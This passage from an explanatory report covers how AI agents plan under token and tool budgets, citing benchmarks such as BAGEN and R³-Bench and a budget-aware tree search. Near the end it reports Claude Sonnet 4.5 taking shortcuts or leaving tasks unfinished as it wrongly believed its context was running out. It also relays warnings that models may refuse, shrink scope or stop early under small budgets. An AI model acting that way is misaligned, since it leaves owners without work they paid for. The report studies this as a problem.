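Under the enforced cap, the budget sentence raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points over no sentence, but the unrelated sentence raised it by 7.2. The 95% confidence interval for this 2.8-point difference runs from 6.2 points in favor of the unrelated sentence to 0.7 points in favor of the budget sentence. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral line in the same place (58.0% and 58.7%).

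The cap itself had a much larger effect. Without any added sentence, it lowered success by 20 points and cut the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179.

These results are consistent with the gains on SWE-bench Verified. A budget of 1,532 tokens covered about two attempts at a short repair, which left the agent little to plan. An agent with 50 tool calls has many more choices, and a larger model may make better use of information about its remaining budget. But Liu and colleagues did not compare against a neutral sentence, so some of their gain may have come from the extra text.

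### Predicting what a task still needs

To plan with a balance, an agent also has to estimate how much the rest of the task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B. They recorded complete runs without telling the agents to stay within a budget. For every turn except the last, they then replayed the run up to that point and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

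The table shows how often the range contained the true amount in runs that succeeded.

| Task | Budget | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 2,500 tokens | 8.8% | 46.4% |
| Answering questions by searching | 3,500 tokens | 0% | 36.5% |
| Fixing software problems | 160 turns | 6.5% | 44.3% |
| Running a simulated warehouse | Money, time and storage space | 17.3% | 50.2% |

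On every task, every model underestimated the cost more often than it overestimated it. Models that were better at a task were not necessarily better at predicting its cost. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most search tasks (75.8%), but its estimated ranges were right 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that the task was possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

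Even so, the warnings could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model predicted it could not succeed would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings do not subtract the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every turn, and they were close to zero on the search tasks, where most runs were short.

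Training improved yes-or-no predictions of success more than numerical estimates. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy at predicting whether a Sokoban run would succeed. After further training, the ranges it predicted still contained the true amount only 47% of the time.

### Dividing one allowance among six problems

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of six problems with one shared budget. Each set contained three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order and without labels. The problems came from mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used on such sets without a limit. Models without tools had a budget of output tokens, and agents with tools had a budget of actions. The software showed the agents how many actions they had used and how many remained.

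The researchers also ran each problem alone at several budget levels, then calculated which division of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. Across six models, both settings, both budgets and all three subjects, the calculated division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. With tools and a 20% budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.60 programming problems per set, but would have solved 4.90 with the best division.

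No agent could be expected to match that division, because it relies on knowing beforehand how each problem will turn out. An equal split is a lower standard. Without tools and at the 80% budget, it still did better than the model's own division for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, or four according to its results section.

Models without tools tended to use their tokens on the problems in the order they appeared. At the 20% budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, depending on the model, while an even split would have given it 16.7%. All six models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first.

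Agents that could see their balance made other mistakes. At the 20% budget, most of them missed solvable problems mainly because they had spent too much on others. At the 80% budget, four of the six missed solvable problems most often because they gave up after partial progress. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy in response to what they found during a run.

Wang and colleagues required three of the models to look briefly at every problem before taking a second paid step on any of them. In programming, this rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.60 to 4.10, and the other two models also improved. In mathematics, it lowered the scores of two of the three. The researchers suggest that an agent can tell from test results which programs are worth more work, but learns less from a brief look at a mathematics problem.

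### Letting software adjust the search

Software can also use the balance directly, so that the model does not have to work out when to change strategy. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, call their version the Budget-Aware Value Tree. The agent explores several lines of research as branches of a tree, and the model scores the progress made at each step. The software then chooses which branch to continue, giving each one a weight of

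V^(1/r),

where V is the branch's score and r is the fraction of the budget left. If tool calls and output tokens have different fractions left, r is the smaller one.

Suppose there are two branches, and one scores twice as high as the other. With the full budget left, the software picks the better branch 67% of the time. This rises to 80% with half the budget left, 94% with a quarter and 99.9% with a tenth. The search therefore starts broadly and concentrates on the best branch as the budget shrinks. If the agent still has no answer when it is nearly out of tokens or has no tool calls left, the software makes it answer from the most promising branch.

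The researchers tested the method on four sets of questions that require combining several facts. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B and a budget of 5 tool calls and 2,000 output tokens, an average of 33.8% of the method's answers exactly matched the reference answers. Taking a majority vote among independent attempts reached 19.4% with the same budget and 33.4% with four times that budget. The budgets do not count input tokens, so these results do not show that the method costs a quarter as much.

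A further test, with 10 tool calls, removed parts of the method. Choosing branches at random gave 21.5%, worse than the majority vote's 26.8%. Choosing them by score gave 30.9%, and also accounting for the remaining budget raised this to 38.8%.

*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) describes a later method in which a controller chooses the type of each action before the model writes it. When the budget runs out, the model must give a short answer from the evidence it already has.

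### The code-review and mode experiments

Ye and Tan tested limiting what agents could use while showing them how much they had left. One agent wrote code for 70 programming problems, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes.

| | With limits | Without token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | 50,000 | None |
| Maximum rounds | 3 | 6 |
| Balance shown | Yes | No |
| Average tokens | 3,461 | 34,606 |
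| Average rounds | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

Token use fell by 90%. The agents with limits solved 37 problems instead of 42. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

The causes of the saving cannot be separated, because the agents with limits had different prompts and fewer rounds as well as a token cap. The cap probably never took effect, since the variance in token use among these agents was 10.1 million and a single run of 50,000 tokens would have raised it above 30 million. The remaining possible causes are the prompts, the lower number of rounds and a limit of six model calls. Fewer rounds can't be the whole explanation unless the later rounds used far more tokens than the earlier ones, because the average per round also fell, from about 11,500 tokens to 2,000.

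In the mode experiment described earlier, Ye and Tan varied the time limit along with the amount of reasoning. On the fifty logic puzzles, the three modes had limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds, and 26%, 14% and 10% of runs timed out. Overall success rose from 70% in the fastest mode to 86% in the slowest. If timeouts were counted as failures, the agent solved about 95% of the puzzles it finished in the fastest mode and 96% in the slowest, so the rise may be due more to fewer timeouts than to better reasoning.

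### Better planning or rushed work

Showing an agent its remaining balance lets it stop exploring and write up what it has found before the limit cuts it off. This could matter a lot to an owner who would otherwise pay for a run and get nothing, but none of these experiments measured the value of partial results separately. The best evidence for showing the balance is the improvement in Liu and colleagues' tests, which also gave agents advice on how to use it.

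An agent told what it has left may hurry or give up. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at the AI company Cognition had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished as it approached its context limit, even when it had plenty of room. The model was relying on its own estimate of how many tokens remained, which was consistently too low, so an accurate display might have helped.

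Anthropic warns that a model may refuse a task, reduce its scope or stop early if the stated budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. It advises owners to measure typical use first and start with a budget that covers about 99% of their tasks.

Skipping checks to save tokens can also make answers worse. When Liu and colleagues removed the checking step from a version of BATS that stopped at its first verified answer, accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 18.7% to 15.4%. They removed the step themselves, so the test does not show how often agents skip checks because their balance is low.

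The balance an agent sees can differ from the limit its owner enforces. Cognition gave Sonnet 4.5 a context of 1 million tokens but capped its use at 200,000, and the model stopped taking shortcuts. An owner could instead show slightly less than the limit, to leave room for a final answer. Nabi and colleagues tried this by subtracting the 512 tokens reserved for the next reply from the stated budget. The agents repaired 58.7% of the programs, about the same as when the instructions gave the full amount.
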